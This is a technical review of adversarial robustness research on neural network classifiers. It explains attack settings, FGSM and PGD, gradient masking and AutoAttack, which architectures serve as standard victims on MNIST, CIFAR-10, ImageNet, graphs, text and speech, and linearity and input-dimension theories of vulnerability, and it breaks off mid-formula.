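# The neural networks used as targets in adversarial robustness research, and how their structure affects attacks

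## Adversarial attacks and how their success is measured

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning system get it wrong. The system is most often a neural network that sorts images into classes, and the alteration is usually too slight for a person to notice. The first attacks targeted spam filters and other simple classifiers. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed that deep image classifiers were vulnerable too, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019). The network under attack is called the victim model. An attack's measured success rate depends on the victim's structure, training and data, and on how the experimenters measure success.

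### The attack setting

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give the usual definition in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. A changed version x′ of a natural input x with true class y is an adversarial example if it lies within a distance ε of x and the victim puts it in a class other than y. The number ε is the perturbation budget, the most change the attacker may make, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure distance. The maximum norm, written ℓ∞, counts only the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every pixel value by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Carlini and colleagues concede that such limits match real attackers poorly, but they use them because the limits are exact and because a victim that fails under them will almost certainly fail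 under more realistic conditions.

An evasion attack changes the inputs to a trained network at test time without changing the network itself. It differs from poisoning, in which the attacker adds or alters training samples so that the network learns corrupted weights.

Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong answer. Targeted attacks are harder, so their success rates cannot be compared directly with those of untargeted attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used targeted attacks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with many closely related classes, because an untargeted attack could succeed through a minor error such as labelling a German shepherd as a Doberman.

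Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the victim. In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the victim's parameters and gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks these but may be able to send queries and read the scores or labels that come back. A transfer attack is a black-box attack that needs no queries. The attacker builds the input on a surrogate model, a network the attacker holds, and then tries it on the victim. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) collects more than a hundred transfer attacks. Carlini and colleagues insist on testing defences against white-box attacks, following the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows how it works. A victim that withstands every white-box attack also withstands black-box ones, but a victim that withstands black-box attacks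 may still be vulnerable to white-box ones.

### The input gradient

Let L(x, y) be the victim's loss, a number that rises as the network gives the true class y less probability. The input gradient g is the list of derivatives of L with respect to the input values, so that gᵢ tells the attacker how fast the loss climbs when he nudges value i. For a small change δ,

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ.

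Under a maximum-norm budget the attacker can set each δᵢ anywhere between −ε and ε, independently of the others. His best choice is ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative. Every term of the sum then contributes ε|gᵢ|, and

rise in loss ≈ ε Σᵢ |gᵢ|.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proves the general version, in which the change is measured in one norm and the gradient g in the dual of that norm. With an ℓ2 budget of ε, for instance, the best change points along g, and the loss rises by ε times the Euclidean length of g.

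The formula explains why tiny changes are so harmful. If the attacker chose +ε or −ε at random for each input value, most of the terms would cancel. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 input values. If all entries of g have the same size, the chosen perturbation raises the loss by about √3,072, or 55, times the typical effect of a random one with the same budget. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy first made this argument, for a single linear unit, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The sum of absolute entries also tends to grow with the size of the input.

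This analysis treats the loss as linear, which it is not. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced how networks behave along straight lines through the input space and found more bends in the attack direction than in random directions, the opposite of what a purely linear account predicts. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues nevertheless found that the first-order term dominated in their experiments, and that training a network to have small input gradients gave some protection even against multi-step attacks. The two results are probably compatible, since the loss can keep rising along a path that crosses many bends. The gradient is therefore a good but inexact guide to how vulnerable a network is.

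Structure enters through the chain rule. Write the network as m layers, where layer l turns zₗ₋₁ into zₗ and z₀ is the input x. The Jacobian Jₗ of a layer is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. Then

g = J₁ᵀ J₂ᵀ ⋯ Jₘᵀ · ∂L/∂zₘ.

For a plain layer zₗ = σ(Wₗzₗ₋₁ + bₗ), with weights Wₗ, biases bₗ and activation function σ, the Jacobian is Wₗ with each row multiplied by the slope of σ at that unit. Backpropagation, which computes derivatives for training, multiplies these matrices together starting from the output. Xu and colleagues note that it can compute the derivative with respect to the input as easily as the derivative with respect to the weights. An attacker can therefore compute the input derivative g with one forward and one backward pass.

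The architecture determines which entries of each layer's Jacobian must be zero and which must equal one another. It also determines whether a layer adds its input to its output, which adds an identity matrix to that layer's Jacobian. Training sets the remaining values. Two target networks can therefore differ in Σ|gᵢ| because of their architecture or their training, and the gradient alone is not enough to tell which.

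### From one step to many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, applies the best first-order change directly:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the class they want and subtracts the perturbation instead of adding it. FGSM finds the worst possible change exactly for logistic regression, which is linear, but only approximates it for deep networks. In 2014 it still made one network misclassify 89.4% of the attacked images from MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

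Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))].

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection that brings the result back inside the budget. For the maximum norm, this means clipping each pixel value to within ε of its original value. The attacker usually starts from a random point inside the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. Later work has qualified this conjecture.

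The same paper gave adversarial training its modern form. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that minimise the average loss; adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss within the budget,

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The trainer runs an attack on each batch of images, updates the weights on the attacked versions, and repeats with fresh attacks as the network changes. Goodfellow and colleagues had already done this with FGSM, mixing clean and attacked digits, and cut the error on attacked MNIST digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks they trained on random noise of the same size still misclassified 86% to 90% of the attacked digits. But Mądry and colleagues found that at large budgets, a network trained on FGSM examples learns to resist only FGSM and is still defeated by PGD, so they trained against PGD instead.

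### Three measures, and what they hide

Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the victim gets wrong. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it still gets right under attack. A third measure is the size of the smallest change that fools the victim on each input, reported as the mean or median over the test set. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attack programs, divides attacks in the same way. Fixed-budget attacks such as PGD do as much damage as they can within ε, while minimum-norm attacks look for the nearest input that fools the victim.

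Papers differ on whether the success rate includes inputs that the network misclassified before the attack. If it covers every test input, robust accuracy is one minus the success rate. For a network that correctly classifies 80% of clean images and 40% of attacked ones, the success rate is 60% over all inputs and 50% over those it originally classified correctly. A success rate at a single perturbation budget also cannot distinguish between networks once it reaches 100%. Attacks at 8/255 may succeed on every input for two undefended networks, even if fooling one takes a perturbation several times as large as fooling the other.

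Robust accuracy has a different problem, which is that it counts ordinary mistakes together with successful attacks. A robust accuracy of 50% could come from a network that classifies 90% of clean images correctly or from one that classifies only 60% correctly. The median smallest perturbation, which is the budget at which half the attacks succeed, avoids both problems but doesn't describe the tails of the distribution. A network with a high median could still misclassify a tenth of its inputs after a barely measurable change.

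The attack matters to all three. Mądry and colleagues tested one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8 (pixel values from 0 to 255) in several ways:

| Attack | Accuracy of the victim |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Transfer from a copy with ordinary training, 7-step PGD | 86.0% |
| Transfer from an independently trained copy, 7-step PGD | 64.2% |
| White-box FGSM | 56.1% |
| White-box PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
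| White-box PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The target network was the same in every row. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, since a better attack can only lower it. Similarly, the smallest perturbation an attack finds may be larger than the smallest that exists. Results also depend on the software. Cinà and colleagues ran 102 attack implementations with equal limits on the number of passes through the target network. Different implementations of the same attack gave significantly different results, and some contained programming errors.

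Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the attack budget instead of reporting it at a single budget, partly because the curve reveals impossible claims. With a maximum-norm budget of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, an attacker can turn any image uniform grey, so no model can do better than guessing. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a larger budget, 0.7.

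### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

An accuracy curve that does not fall usually means the attack has failed. The most common cause is gradient masking, in which the victim's input gradients are useless for guiding an attack, but adversarial examples still exist and can be found by other methods. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways this happens. A step that has no derivative, such as rounding, shatters the gradient. Randomness inside the network makes each gradient a noisy sample. Very deep computation can make the product of Jacobians vanish or explode. Masking can also occur unintentionally, for example when activation functions saturate, so it is a possible explanation whenever a change of architecture appears to improve robustness.

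Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and one in part. Against shattered gradients, for example, they ran the real network on the forward pass and replaced the offending step with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. They also listed five warning signs of masking: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, random search finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, the success rate does not rise with the perturbation budget, and it stays below 100% even when the budget is unlimited. Researchers began using these symptoms as a pass-or-fail test, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can pass all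 five checks and still mask its gradients.

Large final scores can be enough to mask a network's gradient. The gradient of cross-entropy, the usual training loss, vanishes as the probability of the true class approaches 1. Multiplying a network's final scores by a thousand doesn't change its decisions, but it pushes the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed this on a published defence, where dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make the attack work again.

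Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the network's scores. The third searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, with a difference of more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. One defence had 89.48% accuracy against the cross-entropy version of PGD but 0.00% against the full set. The drop was modest for a well-trained network, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues, whose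 robust accuracy fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim that it finds every adversarial example. The public leaderboard RobustBench also treats it as a minimum test. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), RobustBench covered more than 120 defences and listed the best known robust accuracy for each beside the AutoAttack figure.

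## Which networks researchers attack

Researchers usually test a new attack on a network that earlier papers have already attacked, and there are only a few such networks for each kind of data. In 2019, Xu and colleagues sorted these networks into four families: fully connected, convolutional, graph convolutional and recurrent. Researchers have since adopted transformers as targets too, first for text and then for images.

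### Small images: MNIST and CIFAR-10

Researchers first attacked shallow, fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. Xu and colleagues report that Biggio and colleagues attacked three-layer networks of this kind on MNIST digits in 2013, along with support vector machines, an older type of classifier. They illustrate the attack with a linear support vector machine that separates threes from other digits and has no hidden layers. Szegedy and colleagues also attacked fully connected networks on MNIST that year.

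Small convolutional networks soon took their place. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so each unit takes input from only a patch of it and many units share the same weights. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked an MNIST network with four convolutional layers followed by two hidden layers of 200 units. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues has only two convolutional layers and one hidden layer of 1,024 units. It is shallower but has about ten times as many parameters (3.3 million against 0.3 million), nearly all of them in the connections into its hidden layer. The term "small MNIST network" can therefore refer to quite different networks.

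MNIST has since lost most of its standing as a test. In *RobustBench* (2021), Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues set up leaderboard rankings for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in a hundred classes) and ImageNet, but not for MNIST.

On CIFAR-10, researchers usually attack residual networks, or ResNets, which are convolutional networks in which each block of layers adds its input to its output. A WideResNet is a ResNet with more channels per layer. WRN-34-10, for example, has 34 layers and ten times the usual number of channels. Mądry and colleagues used a WideResNet for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model they released, which RobustBench lists as a WRN-34-10. In 2019 Hongyang Zhang and colleagues used the same architecture for TRADES, which gave attackers a second well-tested public model of that shape. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that also penalises the network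 for giving different outputs on the attacked and clean versions of an image.

WRN-28-10 became popular in experiments that add extra training data. Carmon and colleagues used it in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), where they added unlabelled pictures to the training set, and most later papers with extra data used it too. The larger WRN-70-16 first appears in the RobustBench table with *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (October 2020). ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters and needs less compute than either.

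### Photographs: ImageNet

For years the usual ImageNet target was Inception-v3, a convolutional network from Google that runs filters of several sizes side by side. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Dong, Fu and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 16 models, eight for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. Six of the ImageNet models were built on Inception-v3, and the other two were a ResNet-50 and a modified ResNet-152. Only two of the CIFAR-10 models were WRN-34-10s. The rest included ordinary ResNets, a plain five-layer convolutional network and a VGG, an older design that simply stacks convolutional layers.

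Some of those six were the same network. One was Inception-v3 with ordinary training, and two more put a filter in front of that same trained network. One filter compressed the image as a JPEG, and the other reduced the number of colour levels. At least three of the eight victims therefore shared one set of weights, so an attack that worked well on those weights would have scored well three times.

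The public NIPS 2017 competition on attacks and defences also helped make Inception-v3 a common target. It used 1,000 images made to resemble ImageNet. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that this set has become the most frequently used of the datasets it lists. The survey's standard defended targets still include several adversarially trained versions of Inception-v3 and the related Inception-ResNet-v2. Some of these come from ensemble adversarial training, which also trains a network on adversarial images made using other networks.

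Newer work on defended ImageNet models mostly uses other networks. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and lets every patch draw information from every other patch. Swin is a transformer that restricts this exchange to local windows, and ConvNeXt is a convolutional network with design choices taken from transformers. ResNet-50 is still used as the ordinary convolutional baseline.

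### Graphs, text and speech

Outside image classification, the standard target networks are often much smaller. The standard target for graphs is the two-layer graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling introduced in 2016 to classify the nodes of a graph. Each layer combines a node's features with those of its neighbours. They tested it on Cora and Citeseer, two datasets in which each node is a scientific paper, each edge is a citation, and the network predicts each paper's subject. Zügner and colleagues attacked this kind of network on versions of both datasets in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (2018). Xu and colleagues cite their work for the finding that changing a couple of edges can be enough to mislead a graph network. With the usual 16 hidden units, the GCN for Cora has about 23,000 weights, while the image classifier WRN-34-10 has 46 million.

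Early attacks on text classifiers often targeted the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running memory. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin and colleagues, 2019) compared an LSTM with a word-level convolutional network, whose filters slide over a few neighbouring words, and with BERT, a transformer from Google pretrained on large amounts of text. Many later attacks on text targeted the same three networks. In speech recognition, the best-known target is DeepSpeech, which uses a recurrent network. Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's open-source version in *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018).

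Researchers now also routinely attack large language models, using prompts that bypass their safety training (jailbreaks) or instructions planted in a document they process (prompt injection). Zhang and colleagues devote a chapter to models that take both images and text as input.

| Data | Usual victims | Layers and approximate size | Work that established them | Still current? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
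| MNIST | Fully connected networks | One or two hidden layers | Biggio and colleagues (by the account of Xu and colleagues); Szegedy and colleagues | No, mainly of historical interest |
| MNIST | Small convolutional networks | 2 to 4 convolutional layers; 0.3 to 3.3 million parameters | Carlini and Wagner; Mądry and colleagues | For quick checks |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 18 layers; 11 million | Work on cheaper adversarial training | Yes |
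| CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-10 | 34 layers; 46 million | Mądry and colleagues; TRADES | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 28 layers; 36 million | Carmon and colleagues | Yes, mostly with extra data |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-70-16 | 70 layers; 267 million | *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* | Yes, for top scores |
| ImageNet | Inception-v3, VGG-16 | 48 and 16 layers; 24 and 138 million | The 2017 competition, for Inception-v3 | Mainly in work on transfer attacks |
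| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 50 layers; 26 million | Early adversarial training on ImageNet | Yes, as a baseline |
| ImageNet | ViT-B, Swin-B | 12 and 24 blocks; 86 and 88 million | Adversarial training of transformers from 2022 | Yes |
| Cora, Citeseer | GCN | 2 layers; 23,000 on Cora | Kipf and Welling; Zügner and colleagues | Yes, as a baseline |
| Text | LSTM, word-level convolutional network, BERT | One main layer for the first two; 12 layers and 110 million for BERT | Jin and colleagues | BERT more than the others; language models are now common |
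| Speech | DeepSpeech | 5 hidden layers, one of them recurrent | Carlini and Wagner | Largely replaced by transformers |

### How concentrated the choice is

RobustBench lists the architecture of every defence it ranks, so the concentration on a few architectures can be measured, at least for images. In the April 2026 copy of its CIFAR-10 table for maximum-norm attacks, 75 of the 99 rows use a WideResNet by a hand count that includes modified versions and combinations with other networks. WRN-28-10 and WRN-34-10 account for 22 rows each and WRN-70-16 for 13. Another 19 rows use other ResNets, 13 of them with 18 layers. Only five rows use networks outside the residual convolutional family: three transformers, a DenseNet and a five-layer convolutional network. The 21 top-ranked defences all include a WideResNet.

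The same count for other tables gives:

| Table (maximum norm) | Rows | WideResNet | Other ResNet | Transformer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, late 2020 | 45 | 35 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, April 2026 | 99 | 75 | 19 | 3 | 2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 38 | 30 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| ImageNet | 30 | 3 | 5 | 15 | 7 |

The late-2020 figures come from an old RobustBench front page, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, which has no entry later than November 2020. WideResNets made up 78% of the CIFAR-10 table then and make up 76% now, although the table has more than doubled in length. Their share of RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table is nearly the same. The three transformers in the CIFAR-10 table and the three in the CIFAR-100 table all come from one 2022 paper, *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*.

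WideResNets dominate adversarial robustness research on small images but not the field as a whole, since research on ImageNet has moved toward other architectures. In 2021 Croce and colleagues reported that every model in their downloadable collection was a form of ResNet or WideResNet, including the five for maximum-norm attacks on ImageNet. The ImageNet list in the software package's documentation on PyPI, the public index of Python software, has 30 entries. Transformers appear in 15 of them, including the top four (one combines a Swin with a ConvNeXt), and seven more are ConvNeXts.

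Even for CIFAR-10, the table is a poor sample of the networks researchers attack. It ranks defences that people submitted or the maintainers added, most of them from papers at leading conferences. Croce and colleagues require a public paper and a copy of the trained model. They exclude networks whose input gradients are generally zero, networks with random steps, and networks that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image, because no standard attack measures these reliably. In 2021 they put the number of papers on adversarial examples at more than 3,000, many times the number of models they had evaluated. The benchmark does not cover graph, text or speech networks.

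The rows aren't independent choices either. Five come from one paper, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, which used a WideResNet in four of them. Other entries add a component to a network that someone else trained. The second-place entry, for instance, modifies a WRN-94-16 that was adversarially trained for an earlier entry. Counting only separate decisions by different research groups would give a total below 75, though WideResNets would probably still lead by a wide margin.

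### Architecture and training data go together

Architecture and training data are also linked in the table. Of the 22 rows with a WRN-28-10, 17 list additional training data, either real pictures from outside CIFAR-10 or synthetic ones from an image generator. Only two of the 22 rows with a WRN-34-10 do. WRN-28-10 has the higher average robust accuracy, but much of the gap is likely to come from the data rather than the network's shape.

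In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), a WRN-28-10 trained with extra data keeps 60.04% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255, and a WRN-34-10 trained without extra data keeps 56.17%. The network with fewer layers has higher robust accuracy, but the training data also differs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

The remaining 20 rows with a WRN-34-10 are more useful, because they hold the architecture fixed and use no additional data. Their robust accuracy ranges from 0.26%, for a defence that failed when others attacked it properly, to 58.04%. Even compared with the model of Mądry and colleagues, at 44.04%, later training methods gained 14 percentage points on networks of the same nominal shape. A few of these entries trained or tested at a budget of 0.031, slightly below 8/255, but that difference is far too small to explain the spread.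 Training alone can evidently change the measured result a lot. Network size also matters. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) has three entries, each trained with 100 million additional synthetic images, and robust accuracy rises from 58.50% for an 18-layer ResNet to 63.38% for a WRN-28-10 and 66.10% for a WRN-70-16. No paper in the table has entries for both a transformer and a convolutional network, so the table provides no matched comparison between those two families.

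### What the surveys list

Xu and colleagues cover four families of networks in their 2019 survey, but they use "image classifiers" to mean only two of them, fully connected and convolutional networks. Five years later, Zhang and colleagues list both again, with VGG and WideResNet as examples of convolutional networks. They add the transformers ViT-B and Swin, some generative models, and CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions. Their survey leaves out graph and recurrent networks, but it covers only vision, so the omission isn't evidence that researchers have stopped attacking them.

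The newer list is less varied than it looks, because transformers appear in it mostly without defenses. It has 15 entries for defended models, including both adversarial training and methods that filter or clean the input. Fourteen of these list only convolutional networks as the underlying model. The exception, DiffPure, uses an image generator to remove perturbations, and its inventors tested it on both convolutional networks and transformers. An attack paper that follows the list will therefore compare undefended models from several architectures, but its defended models will almost all be convolutional.

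If an attack beats an undefended Swin more often than a defended Inception-v3, that result does not show on its own which architecture is harder to attack, because it mixes the effect of the architecture with the effect of the defence. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, describe a similar gap in the work on defences. Researchers had studied adversarial training extensively on ResNets and low-resolution data such as CIFAR-10 but knew much less about it on ImageNet, while they were already debating whether transformers were more robust than convolutional networks.

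### Why the same victims stay in use

Researchers probably choose these networks mainly because their weights are public. A white-box attack needs the target's parameters, and researchers who retrain a published defence can be accused of training it badly. Dong and colleagues chose only models whose original code and trained weights were public. Croce and colleagues point out that even public weights can be awkward to use, because models differ in small details of architecture and in how they scale their input, so it takes time to get many of them running in one program. Croce and colleagues' library loads any of its models with two lines of code, and its list on PyPI includes 76 for maximum-norm attacks on CIFAR-10. This convenience also encourages researchers to attack models already in the collection.

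Limited computing budgets also favour small target networks. Adversarial training with a seven-step attack takes seven forward and backward passes to build each batch and one more to update the weights, or about eight times the work of ordinary training. The work also grows with the size and number of images. An ImageNet picture at the common resolution of 224 × 224 has 150,528 input values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 picture, and the standard ImageNet collection has about 20 times as many pictures. One pass through the whole collection therefore involves roughly a thousand times as many input values. A university group can train dozens of defended ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 for less than the cost of training one defended transformer on ImageNet.

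Researchers also reuse the same networks so that they can compare results. A new defence tested on an unfamiliar network might score well because of the network rather than the defence, so reviewers will reasonably ask for a result on a WRN-34-10, for which many earlier figures are available. There is a clear case that a new attack is better if it lowers the robust accuracy of a known model, whereas success on a new model could just mean that the model was weak. I think this is a good reason to keep old networks in a test set, but a poor reason to test only on them.

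Croce and colleagues report that researchers commonly tested new maximum-norm attacks on the public models of Mądry and colleagues and of TRADES, only two models per dataset, and warn that some attacks may already overfit to them. On the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, the best attack in 2021 lowered robust accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points more than the second best, a difference of three images in the 10,000-image test set. The second best lowered it by 0.04 points more than the third.

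## Fully connected networks

In a fully connected (or dense) layer, no entry of the Jacobian has to be zero or equal to another, so an attacker can usually expect a nonzero gradient at every pixel. The structure of a dense network also doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours, so the network could be trained equally well on images whose pixels had all been shuffled in the same way. Dense networks are a good first case to study because they have no filters, pooling or skip connections that could explain their weaknesses.

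### One linear unit

The smallest dense network is a single unit that computes a score, the weighted sum of its inputs, and picks one of two classes by the score's sign. The derivative of the score with respect to each input is that input's weight, so FGSM can shift the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

That sum depends on how the weights scale with the number of inputs, d. Trainers usually start from random weights of size about 1/√d, which keeps the typical score the same size however many inputs the unit has. The absolute weights then add up to d × 1/√d = √d, and FGSM shifts the score by ε√d. For ε = 0.1:

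| Input | d | Shift in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic, 78 features | 78 | 0.9 |
| MNIST digit | 784 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10 picture | 3,072 | 5.5 |
| ImageNet picture at 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 38.8 |

A random perturbation of the same size shifts the score by only about 0.1 in every row. If the inputs are about 1 in size and unrelated to the weights, the score is also about 1. The shift caused by the attack is then nearly three times as large as the score for an MNIST digit and almost forty times as large for an ImageNet picture. Training aligns the weights with the data, which produces larger scores, but with these weights the largest unit would still need a score above 38.8 to withstand the attack.

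### The linearity argument

Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples in general by the way small input changes add up in a linear unit. An 8-bit image discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should ignore a change of that size at every pixel. They calculated, however, that changing each of a linear unit's n inputs by ε can shift its output by εmn, where m is the average absolute weight, so the shift grows in proportion to n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues later corrected this to √n, because typical weights shrink as the number of inputs grows.

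Researchers had earlier attributed adversarial examples to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, or to overfitting. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, and that this same linearity makes them easy to train. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) passes positive values through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Designers chose such units to make networks easier to train, and for the same reason they tuned older S-shaped units to stay mostly in their nearly straight middle range.

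The MNIST experiments in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" support the claim that a model can be vulnerable without depth or strong nonlinearity. A logistic regression that told threes from sevens with 1.6% error misclassified 99% of images after FGSM with a budget of 0.25. A ten-class softmax classifier with no hidden layers misclassified 99.9%, compared with 89.4% for a maxout network. This gap doesn't show that hidden layers help, because FGSM only approximates the worst-case perturbation for maxout and a stronger attack might have closed the gap. Averaging twelve maxout networks also gave little protection, as the ensemble misclassified 91.1% of the images built to fool it as a whole.

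Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored centre. It misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. The maxout network's confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. This is some evidence that a less linear structure resists the attack, although low confidence is useful only if the system is allowed to decline to answer. Shallow RBF networks also generalise poorly, and when the researchers tried deeper ones, every version nonlinear enough to resist the attack had high training error.

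The linear account also explains why different networks make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues built attacks on a deep maxout network and tested them on the softmax classifier and the RBF network. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network both misclassified an image, they assigned it the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network and the maxout network, the figure was 54.3%. The deep network evidently had much in common with a linear classifier trained on the same digits, though the RBF network's agreement was also well above chance.

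A linear unit has the same slope everywhere, so adversarial training can only balance the size of its margins against ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. A network with a hidden layer and enough units, however, can represent a function that is flat around each training example and still changes between classes. Such a network can be robust, but ordinary training does not reward robustness.

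### Input dimension in deeper networks

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extended the √d calculation from one unit to whole networks. They proved that at initialization the sum of the absolute entries of the input gradient grows in proportion to √d, whatever the depth of the network and the widths of its hidden layers. The proof covers dense networks and also most plain convolutional ones. It makes these assumptions:

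- A ReLU follows every unit after the input and is off half the time, independently of the weights.
- The units form layers, and no path from input to output goes through the same layer twice.
- Each weight has mean zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its unit, which is a common way to initialize ReLU networks.
- Weights in different layers are independent, and weights into the same unit are uncorrelated.
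- Every input value has the same pattern of connections to the output. This holds exactly in a dense network and nearly so in a convolutional one.

The proof works by counting paths. In a dense network with two hidden layers of n₁ and n₂ units, the derivative of an output score with respect to one pixel is a sum over all n₁n₂ paths from that pixel to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights if all its ReLUs are on, and nothing otherwise. These contributions are uncorrelated, so the expected square of the sum is the sum of their expected squares. The factor of 2 in each weight's variance makes up for the ReLUs that are off, so each path's expected square is about 1/(d·n₁·n₂). Multiplying by the n₁n₂ paths cancels both hidden widths and leaves 1/d. The derivative for each pixel therefore typically has size 1/√d, and the sizes of all d derivatives add up to about √d. An extra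 hidden layer multiplies the number of paths by its width and divides each path's expected square by the same number, so the total stays the same.

At the start of training, a dense network's vulnerability to first-order attacks depends heavily on the size of its input and hardly at all on the network's shape. Smaller initial weights would not solve this, because the signal in a deep network would die out before it reached the output. The theorem does not cover residual networks, whose skip connections break the variance assumption, and its assumptions stop holding once training makes the weights depend on one another.

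Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested what remains true after training by enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256, copying adjacent pixels. They trained a separate network for each size, with the same number of parameters, and attacked it with PGD at a budget of 0.08% of the pixel range. Accuracy on clean images was the same at every size. Without adversarial training, the summed gradient still grew in proportion to √d, and the larger inputs were easier to attack. Adversarial training weakened this dependence, and enough of it removed the dependence, though accuracy began to fall at about that point. These networks were convolutional, so the evidence for trained dense networks is indirect.

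In measurements by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, gradients on the training pictures shrank after the first 50 or so passes through the data and became independent of input size, even without adversarial training. Gradients on test pictures kept growing and still scaled with √d. The researchers suspect that, away from its training examples, a network tends to return to the gradients it had at initialization.

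### Whether dimension is the cause

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, argue that the main cause is how the data are distributed, and not the number of dimensions. Their theorem applies to any classifier, dense or otherwise. Scale the pixels to run from 0 to 1, and let U be the highest density that the images of a class reach anywhere, where U = 1 means the class is spread evenly over all possible images. If the classifier assigns at most half of all possible images to that class, then the share of its images that are misclassified or have an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε is at least

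1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

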